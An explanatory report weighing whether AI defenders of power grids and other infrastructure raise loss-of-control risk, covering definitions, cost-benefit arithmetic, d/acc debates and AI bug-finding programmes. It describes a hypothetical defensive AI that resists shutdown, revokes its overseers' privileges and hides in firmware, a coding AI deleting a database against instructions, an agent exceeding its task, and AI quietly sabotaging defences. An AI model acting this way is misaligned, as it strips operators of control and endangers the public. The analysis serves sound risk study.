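# Does deploying AI to defend critical infrastructure raise the risk of losing control of it?

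## What does loss-of-control exposure mean, and when does a deployment raise it?

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, communications and hospitals, whose failure would seriously harm a country. Companies and governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in very different ways to help defend these systems. At an electricity substation, which changes the voltage of power and routes it onward, one AI system might read the substation's software, find a flaw that an attacker could exploit and report it to an engineer. Another might watch the substation's computer network and disconnect the substation by itself when it detects what looks like an attack. A false alarm from the first system would waste an engineer's time, while one from the second could cut off a district's power.

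The AI that reports flaws helps with hardening, which means making a system more secure by fixing flaws or redesigning it. No AI has to stay in charge afterwards. The AI that can disconnect the substation is a standing defensive agent, meaning it stays in place with authority to act on threats as they appear. It also has access to operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. A mistake in OT can open a breaker, unlike a mistake in an office network, which can lose data or money.

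Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and harm follows. A deployment's exposure is the harm such a failure could do there, weighted by its likelihood. Advocates of defensive AI argue that hardened infrastructure is harder for anyone to seize, whether the attacker is a person or an AI system that has escaped its operators. Critics reply that a defensive AI with wide authority can itself go wrong, in the place where a failure does the most harm.

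Misalignment or a malfunction can start a loss of control. A misaligned system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and operators did not intend. For example, an AI that has learned to keep the number of security incidents low might lock engineers out because their changes sometimes cause incidents. A malfunction involves no such aim. A bug might, for example, make the AI mistake a routine software update for an attack and cut the power. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for deception and unintended goals, treat both faults as possible triggers. They argue that solving alignment would still leave malfunctions, because nobody can rule those out in advance. Either fault can cause a power cut, but the difference matters when an operator chooses protections, because a misaligned system, unlike a malfunctioning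 one, may look for a way around a limit.

Supervision can also mean either having a human in the loop, who approves each action, or a human on the loop, who can stop the system but doesn't have to approve what it does. Because a breaker opens in a fraction of a second, the second arrangement protects the substation only if the engineer notices the mistake almost immediately.

### Degrees of loss of control

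Official definitions differ on how lasting a loss of control must be. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers any risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, uses a stricter definition, which requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

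Two small incidents show how much these definitions differ. A coding AI deleted a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought a dozen eggs for a journalist who had asked it only to find the cheapest ones. Read literally, the Code covers both incidents, because the users could not reliably direct the systems. The Safety Report's definition excludes them because control was easy to regain. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the Code meant to include such cases, since the Code classes loss of control as a "systemic" risk, meaning one with significant effects on the whole EU market.

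Both definitions also cover only general-purpose AI. So does the one in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote for the policy research organisation RAND. It describes human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system. This scope is too narrow for infrastructure, because a program that only balances a grid or tracks incoming missiles can also escape its operators' control for long enough to do great harm.

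Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can easily stop it. A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it, but doing so is hard and may take a lot of resources. A strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

They arrived at these degrees by reading 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. The works contained 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Twelve of the 40 described an outcome precisely enough for the group to estimate its economic cost. The group used that cost as a proxy for both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, and the other four, which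 all described human extinction, were strict. None was a deviation, and the group inferred that people who discuss loss of control do not mean events that small.

That inference is weaker than it looks. Scenario writers tend to choose dramatic endings, so the lack of low-cost failures may reflect what they find worth describing. The count of eight in 12 does not predict how often bounded failures would occur. The group also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so its chart of the two shows only one measure.

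Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which the department used to decide when a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event. For cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the department set the threshold at $100 million. An AI error that blacked out a city and cost $500 million would therefore rank as a deviation, although the department would have counted the same blackout as a national-level event if a hacker had caused it. Operators of power and water systems have good reason to use the lower figure.

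Other researchers divide the range differently. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases in which it is impossible, a distinction similar to the one between bounded and strict. The distinction matters because if control would be impossible to regain, the work has to be done beforehand, through investment that leaves an AI less to attack. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, use numbered levels. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which makes it hard to say exactly when an operator passed from one level to the next.

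### The CyberChain Reaction scenario

Only two of the 12 concrete scenarios take place in infrastructure, and both come from one blog post that Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND published in July 2025. In one, American utilities hand much of the grid to AI systems that optimise for the wrong target and cause blackouts. The other, "CyberChain Reaction", is about a defensive AI.

The AI's task in that story is to secure the nation's systems. Incidents fall dramatically at first, and by 2027 organisations in many sectors have built it into their operations. In 2028 it begins to push for "perfect security". It floods staff with alerts, acts without approval, treats human delay as a risk and locks administrators out. When people try to shut it down, it classes the attempt as a threat and revokes their privileges. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take systems offline,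 but the AI persists in backups and firmware, the software built into hardware, so recovery is slow and the United States turns to foreign aid.

This is a bounded loss of control, because people get their systems back, though late and at great expense. It is also a case of misalignment, because the AI pursues the security its operators wanted by means they would never have approved. The story depends on somebody letting a security product remove its own supervisors. The AI has no hostile aim and does not need to be vastly more intelligent than people.

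Stix and colleagues put the cost at $13.3 trillion, one of the few estimates available. They calculated what it would cost if a hurricane struck the whole United States as hard as Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey in 2012, and got $1.28 trillion. They then did the same with Hurricane Maria, which did damage worth 87 percent of Puerto Rico's yearly output in 2017, and got $25.4 trillion. The published figure is the midpoint. Because the high estimate is about twenty times the low one, the choice of average matters. A geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by multiples, would give about $5.7 trillion. Even the lower figure may be too high, because a hurricane destroys buildings and power lines, while locking computers mostly leaves them intact.

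The CyberChain Reaction scenario shows one way a defensive system could produce a bounded loss of control, but it gives no evidence of how likely that is. It appeared on a RAND blog that Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, introduced as an experiment in sharing insights and hypotheses to complement the organisation's formal research.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Researchers do not agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape control or how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore advise operators to focus on decisions they can already make about where to deploy a system, what to let it access and what to authorise it to do.

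The first of these is the deployment context, which is a particular use in a particular environment. An army may use AI to transcribe archive documents or to help select targets, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context, even though the environment is the same. Apollo Research names critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as environments where high-stakes contexts arise. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects and the setting has features, such as complexity and little time to respond, that let the malfunction cascade. One example is what engineers call tight coupling, where connections are so fast and direct that a fault spreads before people can intervene.

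A deployment can raise loss-of-control exposure without raising the chance of a malfunction. The same model, with the same error rate, creates more exposure when it operates a utility's breakers than when it sorts the utility's invoices, because its errors could do more harm. Not every use of AI in critical infrastructure combines severe potential harm with time pressure. Severe harm is always a concern, since US law defines critical infrastructure by the "debilitating" effect that its loss would have, but time pressure depends on the use. An engineer can take a week to check a reported software flaw but has to respond much faster after an AI disconnects a substation.

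An affordance is a resource or connection through which an AI system can affect the world, such as network access. A permission is an authorisation to take a given kind of action through an affordance. For example, an AI may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post on it. At the substation, the flaw-finding AI needs a copy of the software and a way to send its report, but no connection to the breakers. The standing agent needs that connection, and its permissions determine whether it may read the state of the breakers, open one of them or open them all.

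Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI the least of each that its task requires. They also warn about permissions that implicitly grant others. For example, an AI that may run any code on a machine can act without its supervisor's knowledge or approval, even if the procedures still require that approval.

Restricting an AI's permissions protects better against malfunction than against misalignment. A rule that forbids the AI to open more than one breaker will usually stop a malfunctioning system, provided that separate software enforces the rule. A misaligned system might find a flaw in that software or persuade an engineer to relax the rule. If it had no connection to the breakers, it would first have to create one. So where operators can do without an affordance, removing it is safer. But an AI that cannot reach the breakers cannot isolate a substation during a real attack. Stix and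 colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to push operators towards broader access, and permissions can also grow without anyone deciding to expand them.

A deployment raises exposure when it gives an AI system the means to cause severe harm faster than people can correct it, or when it makes a failure more likely. Whether it raises overall risk also depends on what it prevents.

### Weighing prevented attacks against control failures

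A deployment lowers net risk if the attack losses it prevents exceed the yearly chance of a control failure times the cost of that failure. Let A be the yearly losses from attacks without the AI, r the share of them that the AI prevents, p the yearly chance of a control failure and C its cost. The condition is:

r × A > p × C

The break-even chance is the prevented losses divided by the cost of a failure, r × A / C. If the true chance is higher, the deployment does more harm than good on average.

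Suppose, using invented figures, that attacks cost a utility and its customers $100 million a year and that a standing defensive agent prevents 40 percent of this, or $40 million. A control failure would cost $20 billion. The agent breaks even if the chance of a control failure is 0.2 percent a year ($40 million divided by $20 billion), or one failure in 500 years. If control failures happened once in 100 years, the expected loss would be $200 million a year, five times the benefit.

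Now suppose the utility restricts the agent to one substation at a time. The agent prevents less damage, say $25 million a year, but its worst failure costs only $1 billion, so the break-even chance of failure rises to 2.5 percent. With the same one-in-100 chance of failure, the expected loss is $10 million, and the utility and its customers come out $15 million ahead. The restriction reduces the benefit by more than a third, but the deployment now does more good than harm.

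RAND researchers took a similar approach in an October 2025 report, where they asked what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. An operator can use this approach without knowing p, by working out how reliable the system would have to be and then asking whether anyone could show that it is.

Usually nobody could, because nobody has measured these inputs well. Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any scenario is, and Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, how safeguards would affect them or what the best warning signs are. They also caution that models may behave differently in tests than in use. A record without failures gives only limited assurance. By a common statistical rule of thumb, n years without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 3/n. Showing that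 it is below 0.2 percent would take 1,500 failure-free years of operation, for instance 15 years at 100 utilities. This assumes that the system never changes and that the utilities' failures are independent, but developers update AI models often and 100 copies of one model share its flaws.

The formula also assumes that failure is a single event at a specific time. If control is lost gradually, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect, there may be no such event to count, and an operator may notice the change only when trying to reverse it.

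Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability that a single misalignment or malfunction would lead to a loss of control. They argue that most paths from this state eventually lead to one. Arithmetic partly supports this, since a 0.2 percent chance each year becomes almost 10 percent over 50 years. But the deployment also prevents more attacks the longer it runs. If people can recover from a loss of control, the deployment should be judged by how often one happens and how much harm it does, rather than by whether one ever happens.

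If they cannot recover, expected cost understates the loss, since no later year's savings can make up for it. Stix and colleagues value human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that prices a human life at $50,000. At that value, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction has an expected cost of about $544 million a year, so a defensive system that saved $600 million a year would pass a cost-benefit test. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, and the method is at fault because it treats extinction as a financial loss that savings can offset. Stix and colleagues also depart from cost-benefit reasoning here, since they would reject some deployments, such as direct AI control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

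*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) takes a related objection much further, accusing AI technologists of using an arms race with China, and a cost-benefit case for rapid adoption, to justify discarding nuclear-era safety thresholds. The objection is strongest where a failure would be irreversible or where p is little more than a guess, because an optimistic guess can then justify almost any deployment. A fixed limit on what the AI can reach does not depend on that guess. Comparing prevented losses with expected harm is still useful for failures that people can contain, as long as C includes the losses of everyone the blackout would affect, not only those of the utility that bought the system.

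## Why do advocates say defensive AI lowers the overall risk?

Advocates of defensive AI focus on the losses it prevents, including any that an escaped AI system would cause. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, has made this case at length as part of a wider theory about which technologies people should build first.

### Defensive acceleration

In late 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto urging faster technological progress. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, agreed that delay does great harm but argued that the direction of progress matters too, because pursuing profit will not lead people to the safest technologies. He called his alternative d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised and differential. He proposed speeding up technologies that make protecting easier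 than attacking, and preferring those that spread power widely.

"Differential" refers to an older idea, differential technology development. Buterin traces it to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and recommends a 2022 account of it by University of Oxford researchers. Much of the idea is about the order in which technologies are developed. Suppose companies will eventually build both an AI that can break into power grids and one that can repair the grids' software. People are safer if the repairing AI comes first, even if nobody can prevent the other. Governments and funders can therefore reduce risk by changing the order, without banning anything.

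Buterin gives two reasons for putting defence first. When defence is easy, fewer people die and attackers destroy less. Free societies also survive more easily, because people have less need of a powerful protector. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent while it left much of its government to small provinces. He applies the same reasoning to computers, arguing that a more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers.

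The second reason is why d/acc includes decentralisation as well as defence. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin considers what would happen if defensive technology sped up under a central authority. He argues that the central authority is often the source of risk, and he wants protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". A single AI guarding every substation in a country would not meet this condition, however well it stopped hackers.

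Buterin's essays recommend several techniques for computer security. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification. Sandboxing confines a program so that a flaw in it does not expose the rest of the machine, as when a web browser stops a site from reading a user's files. Secure hardware keeps the most sensitive operations on a separate chip, which can stay safe even if someone hacks the rest of the device. Buterin cites cryptocurrency as evidence of progress. Anyone who could hack into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of the money has stayed where it was for over a decade. This is encouraging, but a wallet has a much simpler job than a power grid, whose many devices have to keep communicating.

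Buterin also proposes making the owner or operator of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A utility would then have a reason to prevent losses that would otherwise fall on other people. On its own, this rule would encourage utilities to adopt anything that reduced break-ins, including an always-on AI agent with dangerously wide authority. But Buterin also favours liability for the users of AI, which would make the utility pay for harm that its own agent caused.

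### How hardening could prevent a takeover

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. The argument for hardening infrastructure concerns hacking and has four steps.

1. An escaped AI is software. To survive a shutdown it needs other computers, and to cause physical harm it needs equipment such as breakers and pumps.
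2. Nobody has given it most of these, so it has to take them by exploiting flaws, stealing passwords or deceiving staff.
3. Hardening removes flaws and separates systems from each other, so each attempt is less likely to succeed and opens up less.
4. A takeover that requires many systems therefore becomes less likely, and a partial one does less damage.

An example with invented figures shows how much this could help. Suppose a takeover requires ten separately protected systems, and the AI has a 95 percent chance of seizing each, which gives it about a 60 percent chance of seizing all ten. If hardening reduces the chance for each system to 70 percent, the chance of seizing all ten falls to about 3 percent. But the AI would still seize seven systems on average, compared with 9.5 before, and could do enormous damage with them. Moderate hardening therefore protects much better against a complete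 takeover than against a partial one. The example assumes that the systems fail independently. If all ten used the same flawed software, an AI that found the flaw could seize them all.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In its darker ending, a superhuman AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and disease sensors in buildings. Defenders would not have to stop an attack completely, he adds, because a high chance that it would partly fail could deter a powerful AI from trying.

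Deterrence works only on a system that weighs the consequences of failure. It might restrain an AI that already had a strong position to lose, but it would not prevent a malfunction. It also would not stop a defensive AI like the one in the CyberChain Reaction scenario, which already had access to the systems and locked people out in the name of security.

Buterin expects defence to win in software in the long run. If developers have AI that finds bugs as well as an attacker's AI does, they can find the bugs before they release the code. He allows for two exceptions, programs that don't need to be very secure and flaws that arise because human intentions are hard to specify. He thinks neither matters to whether an attacker can take over a system that keeps people alive. That is plausible for break-ins, but it can also be hard to specify what infrastructure should do. Engineers may disagree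 about when a substation should disconnect itself, and a proof that no outsider can get in does not settle that.

Buterin supports his forecast with an AI-generated survey that shows a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts and that his arguments are speculative. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economics, arguing that if AI makes writing code almost free, companies no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features. Whether AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers is a separate empirical question.

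### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports how officials and analysts responded to a simulated attack by escaped AI in a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The researchers ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

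In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories.

The best response depended on who the attacker was. If it was China, participants wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense in either case. These included hardening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots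 and vehicles.

Smith and colleagues also list resilient infrastructure as one of three priorities for preparing in advance, which they do not rank. The other two are the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly and a detailed response plan. Participants wanted resilience beforehand because many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread widely. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Unlike measures to keep intruders out, backups limit the damage after an AI has got in, even if that AI is the operator's own.

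The exercise shows what experienced people would want in such a crisis, but does not test whether hardening works. The designers decided in advance that the AI would break in and spread, and no group played the same crisis with better-protected infrastructure. The team said later runs might include such a version.

### Why the argument favours hardening over standing agents

Once a developer fixes a flaw and users install the fix, criminals, foreign governments and escaped AI systems can no longer get in through that flaw. The fix still works even if the AI that found the flaw later malfunctions. A standing agent can also keep attackers out, but it needs passwords and connections to do so, and an escaped AI that took over the agent would gain all of them. Both approaches therefore prevent losses, but fixing flaws adds little to the chance of a control failure, while running a standing agent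 raises it.

Buterin makes a related distinction in his reply to "AI 2027", preferring defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". He warns that a powerful AI could subvert a top-down defence and use it to attack. He was thinking mainly of worldwide surveillance, but the warning applies to any defence with authority over what it protects. His follow-up essay on d/acc also recommends building AI as a tool rather than as a highly autonomous agent. Someone who accepts Buterin's case for defence therefore has reason to be wary of giving wide powers to a permanently running agent.

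Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a hardening project by the AI company and its partner Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share. This kind of proof, called formal verification, used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

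The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of inputs to see whether any make it crash, but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The team turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input below 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test entry points. They apply to the compiled code that a processor runs, so they would also catch an error that a compiler introduced when translating the program.

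OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian software news site, reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One bug, in the libexpat library, could make a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

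People do not need to read all 180 million lines of proof, which would be impossible. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small program, itself verified by people, checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so it does not matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. This also protects against misalignment, because a model that deliberately left a crash-causing flaw in a library could not hide it behind a false proof. It could still hide something that the specification did not cover. For example, a program that never crashes might accept a secret password. People therefore still have to check the specification and review any changes to the code.

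Utilities would still have plenty of security work to do beyond these proofs. The proofs assume a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so equipment with a different processor would need new proofs. They also cover only the tested ways of using each library. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying small, widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and using other measures for larger programs or when results are needed sooner. Buterin himself called formal verification "not a panacea" in a 2026 essay, according to Tradebytes (2026). Windows on Theory points out that many hospitals and city halls cannot afford full-time security staff to install updates and configure systems correctly, and that people still fall for scams.

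### Attacks at machine speed

Those remaining weaknesses are the main reason to want a standing agent as well. An attacker can use AI to find and exploit a flaw before anyone has written a fix. Once a fix exists, the utility may take months to install it, because it may have to take equipment out of service. Anthropic considers the standard defences against cyberattacks insufficient now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs. If an intruder can cross a network in seconds, an engineer who has to approve every response will often be too late. At least some participants in each run of the Robot Insurgency exercise argued that stopping AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defence.

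Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* agrees that racing to patch each new flaw is a losing strategy and recommends proving that flaws are absent. Galois specialises in such proofs, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them. Proofs also do little for old equipment that nobody has verified or replaced, and that equipment needs protection in the meantime.

Kokotajlo (2025) makes a broader case for active defence in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of Buterin's reply. He agrees that protecting potential victims ("armouring the sheep") is better where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. The comparison fits some infrastructure better than others. A developer can copy a software fix to millions of users at almost no cost, but replacing thousands of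 old controllers in substations is much more like giving everyone body armour.

The need for speed justifies letting some defences act before a person can respond, but it does not by itself justify giving them wide authority. An agent might be able to block a suspicious remote connection within milliseconds but have no way to open a breaker. A false alarm would cut off a remote connection for an hour, but the power would stay on. This agent would be less useful against an intruder who had already reached the breakers. To decide whether to give it more authority, the utility would need to know how often attackers get that far and how much more damage a stronger response would prevent.

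Even an AI that only hardens systems through routine maintenance can create some of the same exposure as a standing agent. Windows on Theory predicts that AI will help with the tedious work of keeping software up to date and correctly configured, which would be valuable to a hospital without security staff. An AI that installs every update would make the hospital more secure, but it would need lasting permission to change the hospital's computers, even if it never responded to an attack. The hospital could reduce that exposure by having the AI prepare updates and a person install them, but it would then need someone with time to do this.

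### Objections to d/acc

One difficulty for d/acc is that many technologies serve both attack and defence. An AI that finds flaws for a utility can find the same flaws for an intruder. Buterin conceded in 2023 that some technologies do not fit neatly into either category, but he compared defence with freedom, which people still value even though they disagree about what it means. The comparison supports the general principle, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to fund a particular bug-finding AI. His later argument is more useful because it is about who gets the tool and when. If developers can use it before they release their code, attackers will find less to exploit. Owners of equipment already in use also have to install the fixes in time.

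Some critics doubt that defences will be built in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks people rarely build them before the harm arrives. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. The 123-library project is only a partial counterexample, since Anthropic presents it as a response to AI that can already exploit bugs. Buterin's liability proposal is meant to give people a reason to act earlier.

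There may also be little time to build defences. The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that d/acc would work if the world had half a century to prepare, but AI might match human abilities in three years and far exceed them three years after that. He responded in *d/acc* by supporting liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a way to reduce the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. He considers both measures temporary and wants to use the extra time to build defences, so he does not offer d/acc as a replacement for slowing down dangerous AI.

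Strong defence in one area may also not make up for weakness in another. A utility could verify all its software and still lose control of a substation if an AI persuaded an engineer to hand over a password. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, argued that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better attack than any people had thought of. Buterin's answer is to build defences in every area, including personal AI assistants loyal to their users that help them resist manipulation. Kokotajlo replied that in the darker ending of "AI 2027" nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. His objection also applies to standing agents, which are useful only if they do what their operators want. It applies less to software proofs, because a proof checker works whether or not the AI that wrote the proof is loyal.

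Demski also objected that, in the scenario, all the best AI systems are on the same side. People would depend on those systems to design their defences, and the systems could leave out whichever defence would stop them, or build it badly. Tom Davidson suggested that a company could test for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo thought that employees would disagree about whether the omission was suspicious, much as the public disagrees about whether AI companies behave responsibly. Lukas Finnveden replied that a united company would have far more influence over its own AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but he had expected the company's leaders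 to trust the AI.

Formal proofs partly answer Demski. The checker would reject a defective proof written by an AI, but it could not detect that the AI had never proposed a more important project. People would still have to decide for themselves which systems most needed protection.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far ahead the leading AI would be. Kokotajlo feared that even a six-month lead would let it outthink or sabotage the defenders. Davidson answered that building physical infrastructure takes years, which makes six months less important. Buterin agrees with his critics that a large lead would be dangerous. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a small lead can grow if AI improves at an accelerating rate, and that in the worst case a sudden breakthrough would let one developer's AI take over. His reply to "AI 2027" concludes that defence is unrealistic when one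 side is very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. He therefore wants advanced AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, while Kokotajlo thinks it essential to align the most powerful AI systems.

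## What does AI now do to defend infrastructure networks, and with what authority?

Most of the AI that companies now offer to utilities finds flaws in software and drafts patches (updates that fix them), and people decide what to do with the results. A defender's work also includes ranking flaws, testing patches, and detecting and responding to intrusions. AI can already find flaws with almost no supervision. It has much less authority over running equipment, although the US Army wants to buy agents that would change its networks without asking anyone.

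### Finding flaws

The largest programme is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave a group of big technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released publicly because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access. On the launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

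The model found nearly all of the early flaws without human steering, and often wrote the code to exploit them too. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

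By 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water, health care and communications providers. Many of the new organisations supply code that others rely on, so one fix can protect many utilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

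The totals have since grown considerably. Between April and July the project verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these were high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That multiple may be too high, because the partners with the most to report were probably the most likely to answer.

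An AI cannot break anything by reading a copy of some code, but other ways of looking for flaws need more access. In penetration testing, for example, a tester tries to break into a system with the owner's permission. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, and Anthropic reports that this took far less time than a human expert would have needed. Because the plant was simulated, a mistake could not have affected anyone's water. The cloud security company Wiz uses Claude to test more than 150,000 of its customers' live systems every week, according to Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity*. An AI that does this keeps its access from week to week, so it creates some of the same exposure as a standing defensive agent, even though its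 job is only to find flaws. In a substation, the tests could do damage, because some old controllers crash when they receive unexpected traffic.

### Deciding which flaws matter

No utility can fix every flaw at once, and AI is less dependable at deciding which to fix first. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked at flaws that had been rated both by Claude and by the people, often volunteers, who maintain the open-source software. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A utility that trusted Claude's ratings would have had almost twice as many urgent patches to install.

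Claude is better at identifying real flaws than at rating their severity. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Claude Mythos had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent deserved the rating. Maintainers often have information that the model lacks, such as whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code.

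Results in a single project can be much worse. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and in November he had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. Nineteen described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's dashboard puts the rate of real flaws at 94.2 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have checked, about 17 percent of the total. It also counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. One project is a poor sample, but its maintainer still has to investigate every report, even if the average elsewhere is high.

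Checking findings by hand is slow. By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, as Poireault reports. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-written reports and suggested fixes, without human review, to the maintainers of projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). A person still decides whether to change the software, but must also check any report that arrives unreviewed.

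The US government announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to help with the ranking, after issuing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. According to S&P Global (2026), Gold Eagle will use models such as Mythos to send federal agencies and private companies prioritised information about threats and how to fix them. This gives the AI influence over what a utility patches first, but no access to the utility's equipment.

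### Writing and testing patches

AI also writes many of the fixes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition in which teams built AI systems that found and patched flaws on their own in open-source code used in critical infrastructure. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to write patches for their own products. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets out a design for a Defense Factory, in which AI agents find flaws, confirm them and prepare tested fixes "for review". Under this design, a person would review a fix before it goes into software that thousands of substations might run.

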